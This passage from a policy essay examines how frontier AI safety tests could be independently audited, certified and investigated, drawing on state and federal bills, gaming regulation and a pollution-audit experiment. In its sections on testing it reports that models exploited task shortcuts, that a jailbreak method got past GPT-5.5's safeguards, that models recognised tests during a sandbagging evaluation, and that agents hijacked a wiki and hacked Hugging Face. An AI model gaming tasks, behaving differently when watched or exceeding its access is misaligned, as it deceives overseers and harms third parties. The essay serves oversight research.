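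| Producing the event | Developer's model | Developer's model | Developer's model | Developer's model |
| Measuring | Developer, with outsiders if it wishes | Developer and, with exceptions, outside evaluators | Developer; auditor checks compliance | Developer and IVO |
| Judging against a threshold | Developer | Developer; Commission can investigate | Developer; auditor judges compliance | Developer; IVO judges precautions |
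| Settling (release) | Developer | Developer, unless the Commission intervenes | Developer | Developer, unless the Secretary of Commerce intervenes |
| Publishing | Developer | Developer, which also reports to the Commission | Developer | Developer; government can review redactions |
| Profiting | Developer | Developer | Developer; auditor earns a fee | Developer; auditor and IVO earn fees |

The FRONTIER Act would also bar states from imposing their own rules on transparency, audits and incident reports about catastrophic AI risks. The office of Rep. Lori Trahan, one of the sponsors, says the ban targets the California, New York and Illinois laws. The bill does not delay this ban, but its requirements to publish a framework and undergo an audit would begin a year after enactment at the earliest. Large developers could therefore go months without these duties under either state or federal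 law.

The bill has no whistleblower protections. State protections might survive, because the ban concerns what developers disclose rather than what their employees do. A court might have to decide whether they do survive.

### Is the federal bill worth its costs?

The best argument for an IVO is that publication can't settle many safety questions. Brundage and colleagues point out that important details are often confidential for good reason and require expertise to interpret. Companies already share confidential information with financial auditors, security testers and potential buyers under controlled conditions. An IVO could examine failed tests and internal models that never appear in a system card.

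Cost is a fairly weak objection for the biggest companies. A team of 50 assessors at $500,000 each would cost $25 million a year, or 0.75% of the minimum AI spending in the top tier. The objection is stronger for a start-up that has raised a lot of money but sells little. A company could enter the middle tier with revenue of about $17 million a year, and a $2 million audit would cost 12% of that revenue.

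Data exposure is a more serious problem. Thieves have stolen research secrets from at least two leading AI companies, according to Brundage and colleagues, and an IVO with several clients would be an attractive target. The bill lets developers impose narrowly tailored security rules, and the IVO's report must describe any material limit on its access. Keeping the most sensitive files on the developer's premises would reduce the risk of theft, but it would make the IVO's work slower and harder for anyone else to check.

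Critics also worry about capture, which happens when a regulated company gains influence over the rules or the people who enforce them. The bill's heaviest duties fall on the largest companies, so it is unlikely to help them crush small rivals. The IVOs are easier to capture, because only a few companies would need one and each could choose its own. The bill would require Congress's audit office to report every year on whether IVOs remain independent. The ban on state rules would also leave developers with one set of officials to lobby instead of several.

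### The terms of voluntary testing

Until such rules apply, most outside evaluators work under private contracts. Brundage and colleagues found that these contracts vary widely and that some developers don't name their evaluators. Even METR's agreements with Anthropic differed from one another in the powers they gave the company over what METR could publish.

In its May 2026 playbook, OpenAI concentrates on the quality of the tests. It asks evaluators to report the exact claim they tested, the version of the model, its tools and safeguards, the budget, and their checks for misleading results. In one of the playbook's examples, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, raised the budget for a hacking test from 10 million to 100 million tokens. Performance improved by up to 59% and was still rising, so a score at the lower budget would have understated the danger.

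Evaluators can also overestimate what a model can do. METR first estimated that GPT-5.4 could complete tasks that take a person about 13 hours. It lowered the estimate to about six hours after human reviewers found that the model had exploited shortcuts in some tasks. OpenAI gives METR and Apollo Research, another outside evaluator, access to records of its models' reasoning, which can help them notice such behaviour.

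The playbook doesn't settle who should choose or pay evaluators, or whether they may publish without permission. Developers can also shape a test through the material they supply. In one trial, OpenAI provided the malicious hacking requests that the UK institute used to test GPT-5.5's safeguards. The institute still found a method that got past the safeguards on every request it tried, so supplying the material didn't guarantee a pass.

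Government institutes may still depend on a developer's cooperation, even though they don't need its fees. In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic voluntarily agreed to give the US institute, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, access to major new models before and after release.

AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, deals more directly with independence. According to Brundage and colleagues, it requires evaluators to disclose conflicts of interest, including financial dependence on a developer. It also rules out payment that depends on the result and calls for evaluators to choose their own measures, elicitation methods and criteria for success. But a developer that dislikes these terms can look for an evaluator that doesn't insist on them.

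### How much confidence can an audit give?

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels, or AALs, so that readers can tell a brief test from a thorough investigation.

| Level | Typical length | What auditors do | Feasibility, as judged in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Weeks to a few months | Test several versions of a model, with some safeguards switched off | Already possible |
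| AAL-2 | Months | Repeat a sample of the developer's tests, read internal records and interview staff | Early to mid-2026 |
| AAL-3 | Years | Examine the models' inner workings and any other area of concern | Not yet possible |
| AAL-4 | Continuous | Look for deliberate deception across the whole company | Not yet possible |

They recommend AAL-1 for all developers of leading models and AAL-2 for the most advanced. METR's November assessment had some features of AAL-2, such as staff interviews and internal data, but no access to unreleased models. Audits at the two lower levels can catch mistakes but are less likely to catch fraud. An Illinois auditor could therefore meet the legal standard and still not notice that a developer was hiding its worst results.

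The proposal would bar lead auditors from owning shares directly in the company they audit. Other team members could own shares if they disclosed them, because excluding everyone with shares might leave too few experts. The proposal also recommends waiting periods for people who move between auditors and developers.

Auditors in other industries often have to limit how much of their income comes from one client, typically to 10% or 15%. If all its clients pay the same amount, an auditor needs at least seven to meet a 15% limit and ten to meet a 10% limit. The Future of Life Institute's index covers only nine AI companies, so a firm that audited only those companies could not meet the 10% limit. It would need other kinds of client or a higher limit.

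### Evaluators inside the company

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed stationing evaluators inside the leading AI companies. He also wants mandatory risk assessments, outside testing and government power to block risky training. Under his proposal, developers would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build its successor.

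Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026) that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, had called the plan "regulatory capture". Anthropic could gain if the rules burdened its competitors more. But the government could use the rules to block Anthropic's own training, and the waiting period would hurt a company most when it had just taken the lead. Whether the plan favours Anthropic depends on which companies it covers and who appoints the evaluators.

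Permanent evaluators could see which tests a developer abandoned and how much effort it put into elicitation, which are hard to reconstruct from a finished report. But they would also work every day beside the people they were checking, and might become reluctant to accuse them.

### What stays in the developer's hands

Under all these arrangements, the developer keeps some control over what outsiders see, when they see it and what they can publish.

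| | Access | Timing | Redaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| California and New York | Developer decides whether to admit evaluators | Developer reports by the time of release | Developer decides, within legal limits |
| EU code | Developer must admit evaluators, with exceptions | Mainly before release | Developer can remove sensitive details from public summaries |
| Illinois | Auditor sees what it reasonably needs, under the developer's security rules | Once a year | Developer decides, within legal limits; state gets the redacted version |
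| FRONTIER Act's IVO | IVO sees unredacted records on request | At least every six months | Developer decides; government can see the full report and review the cuts |
| Voluntary testing | Contract decides | Contract decides | Contract decides |

Annual or six-monthly reports can easily miss a model. Anthropic published the system card for Mythos 5.2 ten weeks after announcing Mythos 5.1. The FRONTIER Act partly addresses this by requiring an IVO to report within seven days if it decides that a new ability or a major change has invalidated its last approval.

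Even then, the IVO couldn't stop a release. If it had disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion that Mythos 5.1 was below the higher weapons threshold, it could have told the government and recommended stronger precautions. Anthropic could still have sold the model unless the Secretary of Commerce decided that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk.

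## Could AI safety tests be certified the way gaming machines are?

A Nevada casino can't offer a new slot machine until the regulator approves it, based mainly on an outside laboratory's report. AI developers mostly decide for themselves whether a model is safe enough to release. Before copying Nevada's system, a regulator would have to decide what could truthfully be certified about an AI model.

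### What a certificate could state

A slot machine's payout rate follows from its design. If a machine charges $1 and has a 10% chance of paying $9, it returns 90% of stakes on average. A laboratory can calculate that figure from the program and then check that the machine matches it, so two competent laboratories should reach the same answer.

No such figure exists for a model's ability to hack into a company. The score depends on the computing budget and the "harness", the tools and instructions that surround a model while it works. OpenAI found that GPT-5.5 did better on long hacking exercises when the harness condensed earlier work so the model could keep track of it.

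The number of attempts matters too. Suppose a model breaks into a test network in 2% of attempts. A tester who makes ten attempts has an 82% chance of seeing no successes. A criminal who pays $50 per attempt would spend an average of $2,500 per break-in, which is cheap.

A laboratory could certify that one version of a model solved 12 of 40 tasks with stated tools and a stated budget, but not that the model is unable to solve the other 28. A regulator could still use the certificate if it set its threshold low enough to allow for better elicitation. If attackers might get a model to solve 50% more tasks than the testers did, and the danger begins at 60% of tasks, precautions should start at a measured score of 40%.

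### Tests that the developer doesn't write

Nevada's regulator must approve a laboratory's test methods before the laboratory uses them. Under the Nevada Gaming Commission's rules, the laboratory must also consult the regulator when it is unclear how a requirement applies. A manufacturer therefore can't get around an unclear requirement by finding a laboratory that interprets it in the manufacturer's favor.

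In an AI version, an independent institute would write the tasks, set the pass marks and keep the questions secret. The developer could no longer drop a test after a bad score or choose a threshold that its model is sure to stay below. Keeping the questions secret is difficult because the model often runs on the developer's computers, which then receive them. Brundage and colleagues want developers to agree not to view, keep or train on test material without the auditor's consent. They also suggest planting distinctive data in the tests so auditors can later check whether a model has learned it.

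The institute would need to replace the tests regularly as models improve. If it commissioned 200 tasks at $5,000 each and replaced half of them every year, it would spend $1 million at the start and $500,000 a year afterwards. That is a small sum for the largest developers, but few experts can write such tasks.

Developers could fairly object that they know their own models best, and that outsiders' secret tests may be out of date or faulty. OpenAI warns that tasks with missing files, wrong answers or unfair scoring are common. The institute could let developers propose tasks and report faults but make the final decision itself, as Nevada does when manufacturers object to its technical standards. It could run each test with a standard harness and with the developer's recommended one, remove any successes that came from shortcuts, and use the higher score. It could also publish questions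 it no longer uses so that others could judge their quality.

Fixed tests make models easier to compare, but they can miss dangers nobody expected. Brundage and colleagues want auditors free to choose their own measures and to widen an investigation midway. The institute could reserve a quarter of the testing time for this.

### Approval for one version

Nevada ties its approval of a gaming machine to the digital fingerprints of the machine's files. An AI regulator could do the same with a model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its responses. An inspector could then check that the developer hadn't submitted a weaker model for testing and released a stronger one.

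A matching fingerprint is less informative for an AI model than for a slot machine, because the same weights can do more when someone connects them to a web browser or a code editor. In a simpler version of this problem, Britain's Gambling Commission says a tested game may need further testing when an operator moves it to a different platform or random number generator. An AI approval would have to list the tools, instructions and safeguards as well as the weights. Customers can also add their own tools, so the tests should include the most powerful tools they can easily get.

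Approving frequent updates would take a lot of time and delay revenue. If a developer changed its model every two weeks and a full test took three weeks, a year's updates would need 78 weeks of testing. If $850 million of quarterly revenue were at stake, as in the earlier example, each day of waiting would postpone about $9 million of it.

Britain avoids much of this delay by requiring outside tests only for major updates. According to the Gambling Commission, the operator must record why it called an update major or minor, and a manager must authorise the change. A British government assessment, *Testing strategy for compliance with remote gambling*, reports that operators preferred a yearly audit to frequent retests of minor updates. This shows that the audit is cheaper or more convenient for operators, but it doesn't show that the audit protects players equally well.

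Minor updates are harder to identify in AI models than in slot machines. New artwork doesn't change a slot machine's odds, but a little extra training meant to make a model more helpful may also make it refuse fewer dangerous requests. Brundage and colleagues note that nobody has agreed how large a change should trigger a new certification.

A regulator could require a short automated test after every update and a full test whenever the score changed by more than five points. The regulator should measure that change from the last fully tested version. If it compared each update only with the one before, ten updates that each added two points would raise the score by 20 points without triggering a full test. Developers could release urgent security fixes first and submit them for testing afterwards, much as Nevada's regulator can approve emergency changes orally.

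### When a model recognises the test

A model may behave differently in testing than in use, even with identical weights and tools, much as the rigged lottery computer in the Tipton case seemed normal on most days. A careful reviewer can find such a trick in a program's code, but nobody can yet read a model's weights that thoroughly.

In an experiment OpenAI described in May 2026, Apollo Research tested whether GPT-5.5 would deliberately underperform, which researchers call sandbagging. Apollo gave the model reason to think that high scores might lead the developer to remove some of its abilities or block its release. The model still scored 100% on two sets of questions and 99.6% on another task. However, its written reasoning showed moderate or stronger signs of recognising a test in 52% of these samples, compared with none in the comparison condition.

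The scores are reassuring because the model did well even when it had an apparent reason not to. They are weaker evidence of how it behaves when nothing suggests it is being tested. Suppose another model misbehaves in 4% of ordinary tasks but never when it recognises a test. Testers will measure a rate of 2% if it recognises half of the tests, and 0.2% if it recognises 95% of them.

Nevada's casino trials of new machines suggest a partial remedy. The trials supplement laboratory certification, according to Vixio's *Nevada Regulator Clarifies Need For Gaming Device Field Tests*. An AI developer could release a model to a small group of vetted customers while an outsider compared the model's work for them with its test scores. If the model found software flaws far more often for customers than in the test, the outsider would have reason to distrust the test.

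A field trial can't safely establish whether a model would help someone build a weapon, and inspecting customers' work raises privacy problems. For the worst dangers, testers would still have to rely on realistic tests and on reading the model's reasoning.

### A grader who didn't run the test

Like Nevada's casino rules, the New Jersey Administrative Code's *Casino licensee's organization* requires casinos to divide work so that no employee can both commit and conceal an error or fraud.

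For an AI test, one team could run the model and save every attempt, including abandoned ones. Other people would grade those attempts without knowing which model produced them or how many successes would cross the threshold. Brundage and colleagues also recommend recording the questions, measures and success criteria before testing. These steps would make it harder to keep retesting until the model got a good score, or to look for faults in the test only after an alarming score.

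The extra cost is small. Grading 500 attempts at half an hour each takes 250 hours, or $37,500 at $150 an hour. Having a second person regrade a fifth of them would add $7,500.

Separate grading doesn't fix weak elicitation, where testers fail to bring out the model's full abilities, and the grader may not notice that a broken tool hindered the model. Graders should be able to order a rerun, and another team should repeat a sample of the tests with a larger budget. If the second team regularly got much higher scores, readers would have reason to distrust the first team's low scores.

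### Testers who don't answer to product managers

In New Jersey casinos, the heads of surveillance and internal audit report on daily operations to the chief executive or a manager one level below. But under the New Jersey Administrative Code, an independent audit committee of the board, or a senior executive who reports to such a committee, normally controls their hiring, dismissal and pay. The internal audit department must also tell the state regulator when the casino breaks its own control procedures. The New Jersey Division of Gaming Enforcement has proposed barring anyone from being both compliance officer and internal audit manager.

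An AI developer could give a similar committee control over the job, pay and budget of its head of safety testing. The head could send results to a regulator without a product manager's permission. A manager anxious to meet a launch date could then argue with the testers but not threaten their jobs. The arrangement would require little beyond the committee's time, although disputes might delay some launches.

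The New Jersey model can protect testers from their colleagues, and that protection is worth its cost, but it can't replace outside graders. Everyone involved still works for a company that profits from the release. Suppose the head of testing owns $5 million of the company's shares, and a month's delay would reduce their value by 2%. An honest warning that caused the delay would cost that person $100,000, whoever controls their salary. Paying testers entirely in cash would remove that loss, but the company's directors would still have a duty to look after its finances.

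### Should graders own shares in AI companies?

Nevada bars test laboratories' owners and staff from holding financial interests, even indirect ones, in gambling companies, including those that do no business in the state. The Nevada Gaming Commission exempts only a laboratory's outside accountants and lawyers.

A similar ban would remove an obvious temptation for AI graders. If a successful launch would raise a developer's share price by 3%, a grader who owns $2 million of its shares stands to gain $60,000 from a favourable verdict. The ban would have to cover competitors' shares too, because a grader who owned part of OpenAI could profit from failing an Anthropic model.

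The main drawback would be lost expertise. Brundage and colleagues report that many experts on the most capable AI systems own shares in the companies that build them. Former employees of private companies often can't sell their shares at short notice. In January 2026, the specialist non-profits and government institutes that test these systems probably had only a few hundred full-time staff between them. METR had roughly 21 to 50 employees and Apollo Research about 15 to 20.

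Graders who own shares in the developer could still take part if they disclosed their stake, but readers would have to guess how much it affected the verdict. If three of five graders own shares and all five approve a model, nobody can calculate what those three would have decided if they owned none. Recusal, where people with a conflict of interest withdraw from the decision, works better as long as enough others remain. If four of the six available experts on a chemical weapon own shares, recusal leaves only two to give a verdict.

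A sensible compromise would bar anyone who votes on the verdict from holding shares and require those who only advise to disclose theirs. A former employee who still holds shares could then explain how to get the best performance from a model. Similarly, a futures exchange committee member with a conflict of interest may sometimes join a discussion but not vote.

Brundage and colleagues would ban recent employees of AI companies only from being lead auditors, and suggest that these people could do narrow technical work as subcontractors. They acknowledge that a lead auditor might lead in name only while a subcontractor does all the work. Extending the ban to everyone who votes would make this harder, though a lead auditor could still defer to an adviser with a conflict of interest.

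Small holdings in a developer through broad investment funds could be exempt. If a grader has $200,000 in a fund and the developer makes up 1% of it, a 3% rise in the developer's shares earns the grader $60.

### What changed in Gujarat

A grader that owns no shares in a developer may still depend on the developer's fees. The best evidence on this problem comes from Duflo and colleagues' pollution-audit experiment in Gujarat. Of its 473 factories, 233 entered a new audit system, while 240 kept choosing and paying their own auditors.

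Under the old system, factories paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit, although a proper one at a typical textile plant cost roughly 40,000. Under the new system, the central pool paid randomly assigned auditors 45,000 rupees per audit. Staff from engineering colleges that never audited these factories rechecked the auditors' work, typically ten days after the auditor's visit. In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter received 35,000.

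False passes fell by about 80%, but readings of airborne particles show the limits of that improvement. The table gives the share of readings just within the legal limit, between 75% and 100% of it.

| | Auditors' readings | Independent rechecks |
|---|---|---|
| Old system | 73% | 19% |
| New system | 39% | 14% |

Auditors in the new system still reported far too many readings just below the limit.

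The experiment introduced random assignment, central payment, higher fees and rechecks together, so it can't isolate the effect of any one of them. The accuracy bonus has some separate evidence behind it, because the pollution levels that auditors reported rose sharply when it began. But every auditor in the new system became eligible for it at the same time, so another change that year could explain part of the rise.

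Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts depend on each other. Without rechecks, auditors could keep the higher fee and go on inventing readings, and a lenient auditor would still attract more clients if auditors were not randomly assigned.

The factories' average pollution fell by 0.21 standard deviations, mostly because the worst polluters, which the regulator punished severely, cut back. The share of readings within the legal limit barely changed, probably because factories slightly above it rarely faced harsh penalties. An AI developer would likewise have little reason to respond to a more truthful grader if a bad result had no consequences.

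Gujarat adopted random assignment across the state in 2015, using software so that officials couldn't choose the auditors either, according to J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*. J-PAL is a research network that the four economists belong to. 3ie, an organisation that supported the study, attributes the reform partly to broad agreement among factories, auditors and other groups that the old system wasn't working. A regulator may find it harder to get AI developers to agree that they shouldn't choose their own evaluators.

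### Could a field with few evaluators copy it?

METR's assessment of Anthropic's research speed took the equivalent of two and a half people working for eleven weeks, or 27.5 person-weeks. If each of the nine companies in the Future of Life Institute's index needed four assessments a year, each covering five dangers, and each danger took that much work, the total would be 4,950 person-weeks a year, enough for about 105 full-time people.

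The few hundred existing specialists might therefore be enough, even if many of them own shares. But they already have other work, and the shortage is worse in particular subjects, because a hacking expert can't replace someone who knows how to make a dangerous virus.

Random assignment would also work less well with so few organisations. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the experiment and 34 in the second. With only three suitable AI evaluators, each would get the same developer about one time in three and might want to stay on good terms with it. Even so, the developer couldn't dismiss an evaluator for a harsh report. Each assignment could last two years, since Duflo and colleagues suggest longer terms where auditors need time to learn a client's business.

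Government institutes could repeat a sample of the tests. In Gujarat, the second team measured the same pollutants in the same place with the same methods, so a large gap suggested a false report. But two honest AI evaluators may get different scores because one is better at drawing out a model's abilities. To reward effort as well as honesty, a bonus could instead go to evaluators whose scores the second team couldn't substantially raise, after reviewers had removed successes that came from shortcuts.

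At $500,000 per person, the 105 evaluators would cost about $53 million a year. A levy on developers, like the one that will fund New York's new AI office, could pay for them. Brundage and colleagues also suggest that insurers could pay auditors, because insurers need accurate estimates of risk. But an insurer that covers at most $1 billion of damage has no direct reason to care whether a disaster would cost $2 billion or $200 billion. Brundage and colleagues don't recommend a particular system, because there is little evidence on the alternatives.

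A trial would provide some evidence, but not much. Suppose nine developers submitted 36 models in a year, and a regulator assigned evaluators at random for half of them. If false passes fell as they did in Gujarat, from 29% to about 6%, there would be about one among the models with randomly assigned evaluators and five among the rest. A gap that size could easily be due to chance, so the trial would have to run for several years.

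### One hacking test, graded three ways

Suppose a model attempts 50 hacking tasks, and its developer must add safeguards if it solves at least 25. The model solves 18 with a budget of 10 million tokens per attempt and 27 with 100 million. That 50% rise is within the range the UK AI Security Institute found in its own test. In five of the 27 successes, the model may have exploited a fault in the task instead of hacking the target. A careful reviewer would reject two of those five, leaving 25.

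A developer that grades itself could choose the smaller budget and report 18 successes. An evaluator hired by the developer might insist on the larger budget. But if the developer argued that none of the five doubtful successes should count, an evaluator who wanted more work might agree and report 22. An assigned grader with no fee at stake would hear the same argument, reject only two of the five and report 25, so the developer would have to add the safeguards.

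All three reports could describe the budget and the rejected attempts accurately. They differ because different people make the decisions.

| Step | Self-grading | Client-paid grading | Assigned grading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the tasks | Developer | Evaluator, within the contract | Independent institute |
| Supplying the model | Developer | Developer | Developer; inspector compares fingerprints |
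| Setting the budget and tools | Developer | Evaluator and developer negotiate | Evaluator, above the institute's minimum |
| Running the test | Developer | Evaluator, often on the developer's computers | Evaluator, often on the developer's computers |
| Rejecting doubtful successes | Developer | Evaluator, after hearing the developer | Separate grader, after hearing the developer |
| Comparing the score with the threshold | Developer | Usually the developer | Separate grader |
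| Publishing the result | Developer | Contract decides | Institute, without dangerous details |
| Choosing the next evaluator | No evaluator | Developer | Random draw |

The developer keeps some influence even under assigned grading, because it supplies the model and usually knows best how to elicit its abilities. If it withheld its most effective harness, the model might solve only 20 tasks, even though the fingerprint would still match and the grader would score every attempt correctly.

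## Could suspect AI results be reported, challenged and investigated like suspicious bets?

If a developer withheld its best harness from the testers, somebody would have to notice that the score looked too low. Match-fixers leave a record of their bets, but a developer that understates a danger leaves no such record, so an alert system for AI would need other signals.

### Five possible signals

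| Signal | Who can see it | Common innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| An outside rerun gives a different score | Anyone with the model and the test | Different settings, or chance |
| A new version is far more capable, but the developer relies on old safety results | Anyone who follows public scores | The same model had more time to think |
| A test disappears from the next system card | Any reader | The test had become too easy, or was faulty |
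| Results cluster on the convenient side of a threshold | Readers, if there are enough results | The developer improved the model until it passed |
| An employee reports a problem | The employee and whoever they tell | A misunderstanding or a grudge |

Reruns are the easiest signal to check, but small gaps between scores, like those on GPQA Diamond, mean little. Gaps can also come from differences in method. Epoch AI points out that a developer can raise its score by asking a model each question several times and counting the most common answer. A model with a 60% chance of getting a yes-or-no question right has a 65% chance if it answers three times and the majority counts. This is legitimate if the developer discloses it. Outsiders can't rerun most tests of dangerous abilities.

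In one unexplained jump, the reasoning score of Google's Deep Think more than doubled while Google cited its predecessor's safety tests. To find out whether Google had just given the old model more computing time, an investigator would need to know which weights Deep Think was running, and only Google has that record.

Anyone can compare two system cards and list the tests missing from the newer one. A developer with an innocent reason for removing a test should explain it in advance, as Anthropic did when it planned to drop its DNA-screening test. The last published score also helps readers judge whether a removal is suspicious. A test on which the model scored 99% had probably stopped being useful, but a developer should explain why it dropped a test when the model was two points short of the threshold. Comparing cards can't reveal a test that the developer ran but never published.

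It takes many results to distinguish suspicious clustering from chance. If honest scores near a threshold were equally likely to fall on either side, at least 16 out of 20 would land on the convenient side only 0.6% of the time, but at least four out of five would do so 19% of the time. AI developers publish so few comparable results that four out of five is the more realistic case. There is also a good innocent explanation. xAI may have trained Grok 4.1 Thinking to lie less until it met the 50% limit, which is what the limit was for. Internal records would show whether xAI had changed the model between tests or kept retesting the same one.

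Staff reports can reveal information missing from a system card, but making them is risky. *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026) describes how OpenAI fired three safety researchers for allegedly sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation. OpenAI said they had broken its rules on sensitive information. Nobody has disclosed exactly what they shared, and it may have had nothing to do with a safety incident. Charlie Bullock, a policy director at the research group LawAI, wrote on X that California law protects employees who report internally or to the government, but not to a private group. An AI alert system would therefore get more staff reports if the law treated it as part of the government.

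### Who loses from a flattering result?

A bookmaker loses money when it takes bets on a fixed match, but a developer that understates a danger loses nothing unless somebody finds out. Its competitors, its customers, insurers and the public are harmed instead.

Competitors have the expertise to investigate a suspect result, and often the motive. Suppose a false result lets a developer take $100 million in sales from four competitors, $25 million from each. Any of them could justify spending $1 million on an investigation with a 10% chance of recovering its loss. They can test the public version of the model, but they can't see abandoned tests or the version without safeguards. They may also prefer to keep quiet, because accusing another company of weak elicitation invites questions about their own.

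Customers notice when a model deletes their files or leaks their data, but they are less likely to complain that a developer has underestimated its model's hacking ability, because a lower danger rating can mean fewer restrictions on how they use the model.

Insurers could require private data as a condition of cover, before anything goes wrong. Hovenkamp (2026) notes in *Antitrust and AI’s Threat to Humanity* that insurers often belong to the private organisations that set product standards, and sometimes refuse to insure products that fail those standards. This would work best for losses within the policy limit.

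The public has the most to lose from a hidden danger, but each person has the least reason to look for one. If a danger imposes a total expected loss of $150 million on 300 million people, each person's expected loss is 50 cents, which wouldn't justify spending even an hour on the system card.

Outsiders sometimes find problems. According to Nolan, OpenAI reportedly knew for months that its AI agents had hijacked a German wiki, but disclosed this only after independent researchers had revealed it. The agents had left visible traces on somebody else's website. In the week of the firings, OpenAI also alerted more than 100 organisations to misbehaviour by its agents. Any that hadn't noticed the misbehaviour could not have reported it themselves. An understated test score leaves no such traces for outsiders to notice.

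### Could developers pool their alerts?

AI developers could compare alerts about some kinds of misuse, as bookmakers do with suspicious bets, because a criminal blocked by one company may try another. They could help less with a suspect test result, because a competitor could rerun a public test but would have no records of what happened inside the accused company.

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI already share some security information through the Frontier Model Forum. Only four of the nine developers in the Future of Life Institute's index are among them. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* argues that fear of competition law is a central reason why the six companies don't share more. Chris Meserole, the forum's executive director, testified that members have cautiously discussed how to identify distillation, in which a company trains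 its own model on the outputs of a competitor's, but "have not had a conversation about how to counter it".

Companies may also use competition law as an excuse not to cooperate. The article acknowledges that rivalry limits cooperation too, and that existing law presumably permits some sharing. Its authors' organisation, the Law Reform Institute, advised on a bill to change the law, so they aren't neutral. But their point about uncertainty is reasonable, because a company lawyer who takes weeks to approve a conversation can prevent it as effectively as a ban.

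The U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), a bill introduced in July, would let companies share information in good faith about six kinds of AI security risk without breaking competition law. These include help with weapons and the loss of human control over AI. Recipients would have to use the information for security and limit its use for anything else. If sued, companies would have to prove that they acted in good faith and that other purposes played only an insubstantial part.

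The bill's exemption would probably cover an alert that a competitor's model seemed able to help make a biological weapon. It is less clear whether it would cover a complaint that a system card was misleading, because the bill lists dangers from AI rather than faults in reporting. The exemption would not permit boycotts. Companies could agree to delay a release to reduce a listed risk, but they would have to notify the Justice Department first.

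The limits on purpose matter because competitors have misused safety bodies before. Hovenkamp describes two such cases that reached the US Supreme Court. In *Hydrolevel*, competitors made false statements that led part of an engineering society to disapprove a company's valve. In *Allied Tube*, makers of steel pipes for electrical wiring told their members to vote against plastic pipes at a fire-safety association, regardless of merit. The association later reversed its decision against plastic pipes, which are now common.

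An AI alert could do similar damage. In the earlier example, a 30-day delay cost Anthropic $277 million in revenue. If a single accusation could cause such a delay, competitors would have a reason to file one before every launch. An alert should therefore start an inquiry without stopping a release. It should go to an independent body rather than to other developers, to keep the accused company's secrets from its competitors. The body should know who filed each alert, penalise knowingly false ones, and bar the accuser from any part in the decision.

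### What an AI integrity unit might look like

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning a standards body that could take on part of this work. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, says it would set standards for testing models before release, reporting incidents and certifying outside auditors. The companies hope to launch it by early 2027. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed the idea, according to Digital Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). It would be modelled on FINRA, through which American brokerage firms regulate themselves.

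The companies originally wanted federal oversight but are going ahead without it, after a draft executive order failed to win enough support within the Trump administration. They haven't said what enforcement powers the new body would have. Six companies also signed a White House plan in September that includes independent audits, but its commitments are only "morally binding" (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*).

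A private body can discipline its members. Hovenkamp says members may agree not to use a product the body has identified as unsafe, and that courts usually approve reasonable standards. But the body has no power over a developer that doesn't join, and employees who contacted it might have no legal protection. The Midas Project suggests copying American accounting, in which a non-profit with technical expertise writes the standards and a federal regulator oversees it.

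An AI integrity unit would also need the power to obtain evidence. After OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face, OpenAI gave the research groups METR and Redwood Research six days of access, and critics said METR got too little time. A unit with legal powers could require a developer to preserve its test records, hand over unpublished results, let staff speak privately and rerun a test under supervision. Government lawyers can already demand some of this. California's attorney general issued an investigative subpoena to OpenAI in the autumn, but that office also has to enforce the state's other laws.

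The unit should demand stronger evidence as the consequences get worse.

| Decision | Evidence needed | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Ask the developer to explain | An unexplained signal | Investigators |
| Open a full investigation | Reasonable suspicion after hearing the explanation | Investigators |
| Correct a published result | The result is more likely than not to be misleading | Independent panel |
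| Fine a developer for deception | Clear and convincing proof that it misled readers deliberately | Independent panel |
| Restrict a model in an emergency | Credible evidence of imminent danger | Government |

The unit could correct a misleading score without proving that anybody lied, which is hard to prove when the cause is weak elicitation. Asking for an explanation first would also save money. METR's assessment of Anthropic took 27.5 person-weeks. At $500,000 per person a year, a full investigation that took as much work would cost about $290,000. The unit could investigate 20 cases a year for about $6 million, but investigating all 100 of 100 alerts would cost $29 million.

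Someone other than the head of investigations should appoint the panel, to avoid the incomplete separation found in tennis. Panel members should hold no shares in AI companies and should serve a single long term, so they needn't worry about reappointment.

Developers should be able to appeal to a court, but the process should be quick because a newer model may replace the disputed one within a few months. The panel could rule within 30 days and publish its correction immediately, marked as under appeal if necessary. A developer that won its appeal would still have suffered some damage to its reputation, so the unit should publicise the reversal as prominently as the correction.

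A compulsory levy should pay for all this, because voluntary funding can make critics cautious. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) quotes Dan Hendrycks, who signed a public statement criticising Anthropic. He said numerous AI safety groups privately agreed with the statement but felt unable to sign it without risking relationships or future funding. This is one critic's account of private conversations, but groups that depend on the industry have an obvious reason to hold back.

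California may be the most likely place for such a unit. In November, a report commissioned by its governor recommended that the state be able to order emergency shutdowns, and the state's proposals include independent monitors for AI companies. The governor-elect, Xavier Becerra, has promised to work on the recommendations with the legislature from January. Also in November, Rep. Trahan outlined a revised FRONTIER Act that would set a federal floor for AI law, according to Hashim and colleagues. This would presumably leave states more power than the July version, which would have banned many state rules.

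### Betting on one's own safety claim

A developer could also give outsiders a financial reason to check its results by depositing money behind a precise safety claim. Anyone who proved the claim false within a set period would receive part of the deposit. Liu and colleagues propose a design with the same main steps for prediction markets.

Suppose a developer claims that its model solves fewer than 25 of 50 named hacking tasks, with stated tools and a budget of 100 million tokens per attempt. A false claim would save it the $277 million that a 30-day delay would cost. If outsiders catch 20% of false claims, the deposit has to be at least $1.4 billion to remove the profit. If the reward attracts enough challengers to catch 80%, a deposit of about $346 million is enough. At 8% annual interest, tying up that sum for 90 days would cost the developer about $6.8 million.

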